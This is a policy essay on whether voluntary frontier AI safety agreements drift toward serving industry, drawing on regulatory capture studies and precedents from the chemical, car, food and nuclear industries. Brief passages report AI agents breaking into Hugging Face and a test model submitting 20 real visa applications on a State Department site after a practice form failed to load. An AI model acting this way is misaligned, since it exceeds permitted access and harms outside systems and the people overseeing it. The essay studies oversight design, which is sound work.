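The promise works partly because a team that makes it does not stay careful if its competitor refuses, so the competitor cannot gain by racing against a slow opponent. Anthropic's current policy has a similar condition, since whether the company will delay a model depends partly on what its competitors do. The sanction is also necessary. When punishing a cheat does a lot of harm to the punisher, some teams in the simulations promise to be careful and then break their word.

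The result does not easily transfer to these agreements, because most of them lack such a sanction. American consumer protection law comes closest, since it can punish a company for making a false promise but not for declining to make one. Frontier developers also often cannot see whether a competitor took precautions in the last round, as the teams in the model can.

The model also leaves out harm to outsiders. A disaster costs the reckless team its own gains and costs nobody else anything, so the model assumes away the critics' first premise. To see how much this matters, suppose that a disaster also costs the public *h* times the value of the prize. Recklessness is then better for everyone taken together only if

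*r* < (1 − 1/*s*) / (1 + *h*).

With *s* = 1.5 and no harm to outsiders, the limit is 33 percent, as before. If the public loses nine times the prize, the limit falls to about 3 percent. Han and colleagues let teams that made no promise take any risk, which makes sense when the risk is a failed product, but not when an AI model could help cause an epidemic.

### What the state needs from the companies

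According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an industry is more prone to capture when it innovates quickly, knows more than its regulators and concentrates resources in a few companies. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. The state needs early access to models, which only the companies can give, and it also relies on the companies for information, staff and investment.

#### Information and expertise

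Officials learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that sell them. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies like to have arguments "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else and can produce more of it. Asking academics does not fully solve this problem, because many of them need the companies' money or computers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a policy article by 17 researchers and reports that five of them had business interests in AI that the article did not disclose.

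But expert advice from companies can improve rules. Wei and colleagues themselves regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because it gives officials technical knowledge they would otherwise lack. UK AISI would struggle much more to find dangerous flaws without help from developers' engineers.

Useful advice is hard to separate from self-serving advice because the same person often gives both. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited their employer. Legislators would need independent experts to tell the two apart, and if they excluded the company, they would lose the helpful information too.

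#### Staff who change sides

Officials who hope to work for a developer may avoid offending it, and those who come from one may share its views. Two of the interviewed experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had once criticised the technology industry. After joining Mistral, he lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped the company. Another expert recalled that Chuck Schumer's top aide had gone to Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The aide's move may have helped Microsoft, but it might have had two representatives anyway.

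The experts disagreed on how much such moves matter. One compared AI to the young nuclear energy industry of the 1950s and thought the moves particularly likely, because few credible leaders on AI policy are independent of the industry. Two others did not consider them a major issue yet. Companies also help to pay for technical specialists in government, and the former staffer said that offices with such expertise are sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. That could be because the industry influences the specialists, or because they recognise proposals that would not work.

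Officials can also lose their jobs because of a background in industry, as may have happened to Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher whom the White House removed from the US centre. Banning appointments from the industry would protect officials from one kind of influence, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

#### Investment

A government that wants data centres and jobs has a reason to be lenient with the companies that might bring them. The British memorandum with OpenAI covers both security research and possible investment. A minister who hopes to announce a new data centre soon may not want a public quarrel with the company over model access, even if the company has made no threat.

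*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) argues that many governments treat AI as central to their plans for growth and already depend heavily on the companies' infrastructure. It also cites discussions among German authorities about withdrawing laws to remain attractive to technology companies. These are good reasons to suspect influence, but they do not show that investment changed a safety agreement. The dependence may also weaken once construction starts, because a company can't move a half-built data centre to a more lenient country.

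#### Officials with aims of their own

The premise that the state depends on the companies understates how strong officials have been. American officials took two of Anthropic's models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit a release, which they would hardly have done if they had mainly feared losing the companies' goodwill.

Some parts of the state therefore depend on developers more than others do. A small testing institute without legal powers has to be careful with developers, while a White House that controls exports can be much rougher with them. Officials can also weaken an agreement for their own reasons, for example by stopping their own testers from publishing, or use their power to strengthen it, so a critic who attributes every change to the companies will misread many of them.

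A statute does not remove the problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator could fall under the influence of frontier developers, or of groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, hospitals and media companies. Under the influence of those groups, the regulator might impose rules on developers that are too strict for the public's good.

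### What interviews and press reports can prove

Two studies have tried to map the industry's influence more systematically. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 and counted how often experts described each channel of influence as important in American AI policy. The table lists the six channels the experts named most often.

| Channel | Interviews | Example the experts gave |
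|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying through trade associations |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories, or lending them computers they cannot afford |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details about models and their training data |
| Status | 7 | Elected officials who want to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
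| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Such interviews are valuable because much influence happens in private, and anonymous experts can describe meetings that no public record mentions. But the interviewer showed the experts a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, so their answers depend partly on the list. The sample was also not random. It included one current and one former congressional staffer, and nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

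Fifteen of 17 is a count of interviews, so it does not mean that agenda-setting shaped 88 percent of policies. Most of the experts did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, although many worried about the industry's influence. Some of their reasons are now out of date. One expert doubted that companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors, because the companies had not yet made much money from their products, but by late 2026 investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars.

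Birhane and colleagues used press reports instead. They drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying to breaking existing laws, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Forty-nine of the articles contained arguments used to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The researchers took 25 of the articles from a set that they and their colleagues had collected for their focus on regulation and influence. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the second, so the combined total is a poor measure of how common lobbying is.

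The coding also left much to judgement. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for 44, and had none in common for 35. They then resolved their disagreements through discussion. Discussion can correct oversights, but another team using the same list might still arrive at a quite different total.

In one of these disagreements, a coder had classified a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic pressure on the government, because the article described it as an attempt to build closer ties. The team then limited that category to explicit threats and dropped the case. This was a reasonable way to keep the coding consistent, but the revised category excludes unspoken pressure, which is what the critics' premise about investment is mainly about.

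Even a perfect count would not measure results, because a company that lobbies and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. Many of the instances concern antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour law, which have little to do with testing frontier models. Birhane and colleagues state that their data cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation, but they still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. That may be justified on other grounds, but not by a count of press reports.

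The two studies make it very likely that companies try to influence AI policy through many channels. To estimate the effect of these efforts, researchers would have to compare decisions on which companies pushed hard with similar decisions on which they did not. Neither study includes this comparison, and it would be difficult to make with only a handful of agreements.

### Breaches that nobody sees

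A developer will worry little that breaking a promise will lead to a law if nobody is likely to discover the breach. In the earlier example, let *d* be the probability that outsiders notice, and *q* the probability that a law follows if they do. If we ignore other penalties and delays, the developer keeps promises only up to the level 10√(*dq*). If an exposed breach leads to a law half the time, but outsiders notice only one breach in five, the limit is 3.2. The limit would be the same if outsiders noticed every breach but a law followed only 10 percent of the time.

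Companies have some control over *d*. Experts told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and that developers may answer official inquiries slowly or incompletely. Such secrecy makes a broken promise harder to detect, even if the developer has good commercial or security reasons for it.

The premise is much weaker for changes to the text of a safety framework, because anyone can compare two published versions. Reviewers quickly noticed that Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause and that xAI had dropped its thresholds. Changes in practice are harder to see. A developer's monitoring system could go from checking every task its agents carry out to checking one in a hundred without any change to the framework.

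Accidents, employees and government testers reveal some of these changes. But an accident comes too late to prevent the harm, and testers see only the models and records they receive. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for what happens inside the companies than for what the companies publish, though critics also have less evidence of what happens inside because outsiders see so little of it.

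## What happened to voluntary agreements in other industries

The oldest AI agreements date from 2023, which is too recent to show what happens to such promises over time. Some older industries have records covering a decade or more, and in a few cases researchers could measure what companies did before and after they promised to improve.

| | Responsible Care | European carmakers | Public Health Responsibility Deal | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
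|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and date | US chemical companies, from 1989 | Carmakers selling in the EU, 1998 to 2008 | Food, alcohol and other companies in England, from 2011 | US nuclear power companies, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island |
| Promise | Over 100 management practices, with no required level of pollution | New cars to emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average by 2008 | Pledges that each company chose to sign | Meet the institute's standards for running a plant |
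| Monitoring | Companies graded themselves; outside auditors from 2005 | Official figures on new cars | Companies' own progress reports, then an independent evaluation | Inspection teams that include staff from other plants |
| Sanction | Expulsion, unused for at least the first decade | The prospect of a law | No legal penalty | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs, and a regulator that can close a plant |
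| Comparison | Members with non-members | Result with target | Result with what companies would have done anyway | None, because nearly all companies joined |
| What followed | Stricter programme from 2002 | Binding limits, adopted in 2009 | The Deal faded around 2015 | The institute gained authority and still operates |

### Responsible Care: fewer accidents, but no less pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

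The programme's codes specified which procedures companies should have, but not what results they should achieve. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the code on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Every year each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

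King and Lenox examined whether shame, shared values and the exchange of know-how could change companies' behaviour without penalties. They used a federal inventory of toxic emissions, to which American factories have had to report since 1987. Their data ran to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the facilities.

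The researchers weighted each chemical by how toxic it is, because the inventory includes both phosgene, a chemical weapon, and food colouring. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. A facility's score was

*E* − *Ê*,

where *E* is its actual weighted emissions and *Ê* the estimate. A positive score means that the facility was dirtier than similar ones.

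Companies that were larger, better known or had dirtier facilities were more likely to join. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all company characteristics that stay constant over time, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. Neither method showed any benefit from membership. The industry's total weighted emissions still fell by almost half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

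#### Who joins, and why it matters

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for companies' reasons for joining, which can seriously distort this comparison. In an early version of their study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they explain that companies may join because they find it hard to reduce pollution and want help, which makes the programme look worse than it is, or because they were going to reduce pollution anyway, which makes it look better. The data on output were also poor. A plant whose production had fallen by 20 percent might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80.

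They solved this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although nothing else has changed there. If many such plants pollute less after joining, the programme probably caused the reduction.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so joining cancelled out roughly four years of progress.

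The exact figure is uncertain. The early version found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee, and only with some methods. Before adjustment, members even did better than non-members, reducing this pollution by 11.8 percent a year in the 1990s compared with 2.6 percent. The conclusion therefore depends on the correction for who joined. But the two teams used different methods, and neither found that the programme reduced pollution.

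The same two researchers found a large benefit when they studied accidents instead. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

This result also depends on a correction. The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* report that members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The model implies that members would have had 4.31 without the programme. The estimated effect is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a fairly weak standard, so its direction is more credible than its size.

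They explain the difference by noting that accidents cost a company money through liability and insurance, and that managers can prevent many of them cheaply by giving safety more attention. Responsible Care increased that attention because chief executives had to sign safety reports and faced questions from other chief executives at regional meetings. But reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and a company may gain nothing by emitting less of a chemical that the law does not limit.

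#### Auditors arrive, and little changes

American laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). The programme had therefore not prevented regulation, although regulation might have come sooner without it. The association announced a stricter programme in 2002. From 2005 members had to let accredited outside firms audit their headquarters and plants, and had to renew their certification every three years.

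The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

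Andrew King was more optimistic. He wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry had responded constructively to his study with Lenox and that the changes seemed to be working. But he cited an article from 2005, the year the mandatory audits began, which was probably too early to measure their effects.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that its members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, but it gives no figure for non-members, so it does not show whether members did better than other companies. The comparison matters because emissions fell sharply across the whole industry in the 1990s, while members did no better than non-members.

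Responsible Care was weak on pollution from the start, and its text later became stricter, so it did not drift toward serving the industry. Government inspectors' conduct is more worrying. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned visits from the federal workplace safety agency, and that those visits may have been more lenient. Li and Khanna focused on planned visits because a plant's recent performance does not trigger them.

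Inspectors may have had good reason to focus on non-members if members had fewer accidents. But if inspectors treated membership as proof of safety, the voluntary programme was weakening enforcement of a binding law. Someone who checked only the programme's own rules for drift towards serving the industry would miss this effect.

### The carmakers miss their target

The European carmakers' promise was much more precise. In March 1998 their association, ACEA, agreed to reduce average carbon dioxide emissions from new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, a cut of 25 percent from 1995. DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions* also lists an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009.

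The industry had accepted a number, a date and a standard test, so anyone could compare the official figures with the target. But the target applied to all ACEA members' cars together, so no single carmaker could fail to meet it. A company that sold heavier cars that used more fuel could leave the reductions to its competitors.

After the EU published its review of progress in 2003, the news site Just Auto reported that emissions had fallen steeply in the late 1990s and then barely changed after 2001. An anonymous EU source told it that people within the Commission generally knew the carmakers would miss the target, but it was "politically incorrect to say it".

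In 2007, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), the Commission acknowledged the progress but concluded that the EU would miss its own goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures. The regulation limited the average to 130 grams as part of a wider plan to reach 120. The rules covered 65 percent of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them by 2015, according to the IEA's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*. The binding limit therefore took full effect 17 years after the carmakers made their promise.

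The campaign group Transport & Environment wrote in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that the failure was quite clear by 2006 and inspired the law. It also reported that carmakers introduced new fuel-saving technologies during 2008. That fits the bargaining model, in which companies do more when a law becomes likely. But oil prices also reached a record that year, and several countries began to tax cars by their emissions, so the approaching law was only one possible cause.

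Nobody can tell how much the agreement contributed to the earlier reductions, because no comparable group of carmakers stayed outside it. Critics can argue that it gave the industry a decade without binding limits, while defenders can argue that a public target made the carmakers' failure to meet it obvious and helped legislators act. Both may be right, and which effect was larger depends on whether the EU could have passed a law in 1998.

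The carmakers broke an unchanged promise, so this was non-compliance rather than drift. Officials replaced the agreement instead of continuing to accept missed targets, and the European Commission (2009) noted that it no longer needed to monitor the old commitments.

### England's pledges on food and alcohol

The British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in March 2011. Companies and other organisations signed pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. According to *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*, the deal was based on the idea that voluntary agreements would be better than regulation at getting businesses to take more responsibility for health.

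Researchers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine carried out the official evaluation. For the alcohol pledges, they examined what companies had planned and reported, then judged whether the Deal could have caused each action or the company would have taken it anyway. A count of kept promises does not show this, and neither did the scores for the 2023 AI commitments.

Of the companies with alcohol pledges under the Public Health Responsibility Deal, 92 percent submitted progress reports. But most of the measures were ineffective, poorly reported or already under way, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response*.

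The pledge on artificial trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, let companies promise either to remove these fats or not to use them (Knai, James and colleagues, 2017). A company that had never used them could therefore sign and keep its promise without changing its recipes.

The evaluation had critics. *The Grocer*, a trade magazine, accused the researchers of "an obvious ideological hatred" of gentle persuasion and noted that their report on the food pledges appeared on the day of the 2015 general election. The magazine also thought the Deal was almost finished by then. Susan Jebb, the Oxford professor who chaired the Deal's food network, told *Just Food* that much of the work "probably wouldn't have happened otherwise" and that some existing work might have stopped without the Deal. She knew the companies' plans well, but she was also defending a programme she had helped to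 run.

Knai (2018) later concluded in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* that the Deal had not met its objectives, and that the companies' own interests had largely determined which pledges existed and which ones they signed.

The Deal was therefore weak from the start, and a comparison of its first text with its last would not reveal the companies' influence.

### Why nuclear operators submitted to inspection

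In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The nuclear industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the power companies fund. According to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the companies supported INPO because they recognised that the actions of any one company affected all of them.

INPO develops its standards with the industry but makes the final decision itself. It sends teams of its own experienced staff and employees from other plants to evaluate every plant. The results are confidential. If a plant does badly, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or new management.

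INPO did not have this authority from the beginning. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, some members challenged INPO in its first five years. Senior executives reviewed the institute and made it stronger, although they could have ended the dispute by asking less of their own plants, as critics of voluntary agreements would expect.

The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, refers to the companies' dependence on one another. Another serious accident could have turned the public against nuclear power as a whole, so a chief executive had a strong reason to care how a competitor ran a reactor on the other side of the country.

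Insurance strengthened that reason, because a poor grade from INPO costs a company money even when no accident follows. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says that the owners of American reactors in effect insure each other under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, and that a plant could hardly get insurance without belonging to INPO. He is a harsh critic of the NRC and an admirer of INPO, but the presentation at CSIS and slides from Stanford University's CISAC by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, both confirm that INPO's ratings affect what a company pays for insurance.

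The NRC backs this system with its legal power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company tempted to ignore an inspector from a rival firm had to consider how the regulator might respond.

People who wanted to copy INPO usually treated the regulator as part of the model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

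#### How good is the evidence?

INPO has a much better reputation than Responsible Care, but its effect on safety is harder to test. In their early paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that almost all companies in concentrated industries tend to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves almost no outsiders for comparison. The government also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, so safety might have improved even without INPO.

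Many of the favourable accounts come from people who worked with INPO, and outsiders cannot check these accounts because INPO's reports are confidential. Even so, INPO does not meet the definition of drift, because it gained power over its members after they had challenged it. It remains active and helped prepare the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the latest official American account of nuclear safety.

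#### Aviation's bargain with people who admit mistakes

Airlines learn about some dangers through voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. In the United States, NASA collects these reports and removes the names before others can use them. The aviation regulator normally does not penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. A pilot who misread an instruction and nearly hit another plane can therefore warn others without risking their licence.

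This bargain works only because the regulator could otherwise punish the pilot, which gives its promise of leniency value. The voluntary reports also add to compulsory accident investigations and safety rules. There is little in the scheme that could come to serve the industry, unless officials began to excuse reckless conduct or to rely on the reports in place of inspections.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part by using the companies' expertise and resources, and they make recommendations to both regulators and industry groups. Because they chose two industries in which cooperation had been key to improving safety, their cases can show how voluntary schemes succeed but not how often. A developer that compares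 itself with the nuclear industry should explain why it is more like that industry than like the chemical companies of the 1990s.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

None of the four agreements shows the gradual loosening that critics expect in AI. Companies broke one promise, made two others that required too little, and strengthened INPO. These cases suggest that weak initial terms deserve at least as much suspicion as later loosening, but they are not a representative sample, and researchers would be less likely to study an agreement that loosened quietly.

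AI seems well suited to a scheme like INPO, based only on the number of companies. Six signed the Accord and 20 signed the Seoul commitments, while Responsible Care had well over 100 members in an industry of about 1,500 companies. Members of a small group can watch each other more easily. A large member may also have so much to lose from a scandal that it gains by improving safety even if others do nothing, as King and Lenox suggest for companies like Du Pont.

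But nuclear companies had less reason than AI developers to fear one another, because government regulation limited competition between them. An engineer from one power company could inspect another's reactor without taking away its customers. If a Google engineer spent two weeks with an unreleased OpenAI model, OpenAI would worry about its trade secrets, and reasonably so if its lead were only a few months. Peer inspection, which gave INPO much of its expertise, is therefore hard to transfer to frontier AI. Independent testers can do some of the same work, but they lack the daily experience of building such models.

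Frontier developers are somewhat exposed to each other's accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the federal investigation also covered Anthropic and other companies. But developers do not insure one another, and one may win customers when a rival has an accident. According to King and Lenox, companies in the chemical industry mainly shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing what people think without changing what companies do.

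AI differs most clearly from the nuclear and chemical industries in how easily outsiders can see problems. A nuclear meltdown is hard to hide, and chemical plants had to report their emissions by law. King and Lenox say that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. In AI, the public learned of several break-ins because the companies disclosed them. An AI industry body could therefore praise its members for years before anyone had the data to contradict it.

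Frontier AI also lacks agreed safety standards. The carmakers could dispute whether 140 grams was achievable, but the unit of measurement was settled. INPO's inspectors know what a well-run control room looks like because they have worked in one. UK AISI, by contrast, considers the science too immature to certify a model as safe. Until that changes, auditors may only check whether a company has the right procedures, as Responsible Care's auditors did without measurable success. The Accord's clause on outside auditors would permit this.

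The speed of AI development makes each of these problems worse. INPO needed about five years to establish its authority. Responsible Care took 13 years to announce outside audits, and the EU took 11 to replace the carmakers' promise with a law. Reactors and cars changed slowly enough that a late correction was still useful. A promise about AI made in 2023 will not be five years old until 2028, but the models it was written for are already obsolete.

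For AI, the role of background regulator is split among the European Union, the US Commerce Department, the FTC and the American states, each of which can punish a developer or restrict its models in some cases. INPO's inspectors were hard to ignore because they could hand their findings to an agency with the power to act. The British and American AI testers lack that connection. They can only advise, and the officials who can stop a model don't have to listen to them.

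Responsible Care's mixed results may be the most useful precedent because they suggest which promises AI companies will keep. Stolen model weights and agents that damage customers' systems cost the developer money, just as plant accidents cost a chemical company money, so even a loose agreement may help by getting managers to pay attention. The risk that a model helps a stranger start an epidemic is more like unregulated pollution, and the chemical industry's record gives little reason to expect a voluntary programme to be enough.

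## Institutional conditions that limit drift

Nuclear operators met their institute's standards partly because a regulator could close a plant and partly because the institute, not the operator, sent the inspectors. The AI agreements have neither safeguard so far. The table lists five conditions that would make drift harder and shows how far each existed in Britain and the United States at the end of 2026.

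| Condition | What it makes harder | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believable threat of a law | Loosening a promise after signing | Ministers call a law possible but have no bill | The president rejects new rules; some states have passed them |
| Monitoring by someone the company neither picks nor pays | Breaking a promise unnoticed | UK AISI tests models if the developer agrees | Developers choose their auditors and evaluators |
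| Published findings | Officials quietly asking for less | UK AISI publishes many of its findings | The US centre stopped publishing in June |
| A public body with its own money, staff and independence | Officials going easy on companies they need | Well funded, but without legal powers | Small budget, no permanent head |
| A dated path to law or expiry | A stopgap becoming permanent | No date | No federal date |

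### A threat that companies believe

A company keeps a burdensome promise as long as it expects breaking the promise to be worse. For companies to expect this, the government must be able and willing to pass a law, and companies must know roughly what would lead it to do so.

The British government has the votes to pass binding AI legislation. Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) notes. In January 2025 ministers agreed with a committee of MPs that AI needed its own legislation. They said they would shortly consult on binding rules and give the AI institute a basis in statute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*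 (2025). The expected bill had not appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. This was a retreat from January 2025, when ministers were planning a law, although IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* described it as one of the clearest signs yet that Britain might legislate. In the reported remarks, Narayan did not say what would count as failure.

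The threat may have failed within weeks, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. At Labour's party conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). This was an imperfect test, because American policy had probably caused the exclusion and a British law could not have changed that policy. Still, any developer watching learned that Britain could lose early access to a major model without its government moving closer to legislating.

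Narayan argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but it has probably not committed a crime. Even if Narayan were right, a ban on training in Britain would not affect most of the models people use there, which American and Chinese companies build.

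The threat of federal regulation is weaker still in the United States. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). His new AI task force did not discuss any laws or rules at its first meeting in October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Two days later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory incident reports, MeriTalk (2026) reported, but companies have to weigh that against the president's repeated rejection of regulation. State legislation is a more credible threat, since California and Illinois have already passed laws.

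The White House can also hurt a company without any legislation, as Anthropic found when export controls took two of its models off the market. But companies that fear this power have a reason to please officials, whether or not they keep their safety promises.

Politicians often weaken their own threats to legislate. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker said that the United States feared falling behind China, while Britain feared impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When a government is afraid to pass a law, companies have little need to lobby against it.

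A threat to legislate is also weaker when legislation is slow. Meakin-Durrant (2026), in *Westminster 'must get better at governing for a world with AI'*, reports that Darren Jones, then a senior British minister, said the Online Safety Act took eight years. Parliament has since given ministers a power to amend that act quickly when AI bots produce potentially illegal content. It could similarly pass a short law on frontier AI now that lets ministers make testing compulsory later.

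Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative, called the existing power "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", a British term for powers that let ministers change a statute without a new bill. His concern would also apply to frontier AI, because a minister who can tighten the rules overnight may be able to loosen them just as quickly, and companies would then have to persuade only one person. Parliament could reduce this danger by allowing ministers only to tighten the rules.

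Ministers may not yet know whether a law would do more good than harm, and a reserve power suits that uncertainty. Parliament can debate the law's contents in advance, companies can read what rules they would face, and ministers can act without starting from nothing. Threatening a law is open to objection if ministers have already made up their minds, because they should pass a law they think would protect people better, and companies won't believe they would pass one they think harmful just to punish a broken promise.

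### Monitoring that the company does not control

A threat is of little use if nobody notices a broken promise. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. These evaluators could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's own tests, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all, none of which the department processed. An evaluator who checked only whether the model had submitted a form could have marked the task as done.

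Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may look correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and only the full record of its steps would reveal that mistake. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could read that record.

Embedding evaluators still leaves the companies in charge, however. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. The table compares both private arrangements with one in which a public body assigns the evaluator.

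| | Auditor hired under the Accord | Embedded evaluator pledged in September 2026 | Evaluator assigned by a public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The company | The company | The public body |
| Who pays it | The company | Presumably the company | All developers, through a levy |
| What it can see | What the company agrees to show | Daily work inside the company, within limits the company sets | What a law or agreement specifies |
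| Who can end its work | The company | The company | The public body |

No frontier developer yet has an evaluator of the last kind. UK AISI comes closest, because developers neither choose nor pay its staff, and it has published unflattering findings about two of its partners, but it still needs developers' consent. Experience in nuclear power offers some support for assigned inspectors but doesn't prove that they made plants safer. The chemical industry's accredited auditors, whom companies chose and paid, had no measurable effect, but that may be because they checked management systems instead of emissions.

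Even with assigned evaluators, a company could deliver its logs late or offer the best evaluators jobs. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and some of them would avoid annoying a developer because they would like to work for one. A public body could require evaluators to wait a year before joining a company they had examined, but some of the best candidates would then refuse the work.

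Developers can object that an evaluator they did not choose would have access to trade secrets and unreleased models. Engineers may also be more open with someone their company trusts. These concerns are serious, but they justify a right to reject a particular evaluator more than a right to choose one. For example, a company could reject an evaluator who had just left a competitor. The public body would then name a replacement and record each rejection, so the record would show if a company rejected every evaluator known to be strict.

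### Findings that outsiders can read

Published findings make it harder for both officials and companies to lower their standards. For example, a public record of UK AISI's access to models would show when the institute began asking for less access.

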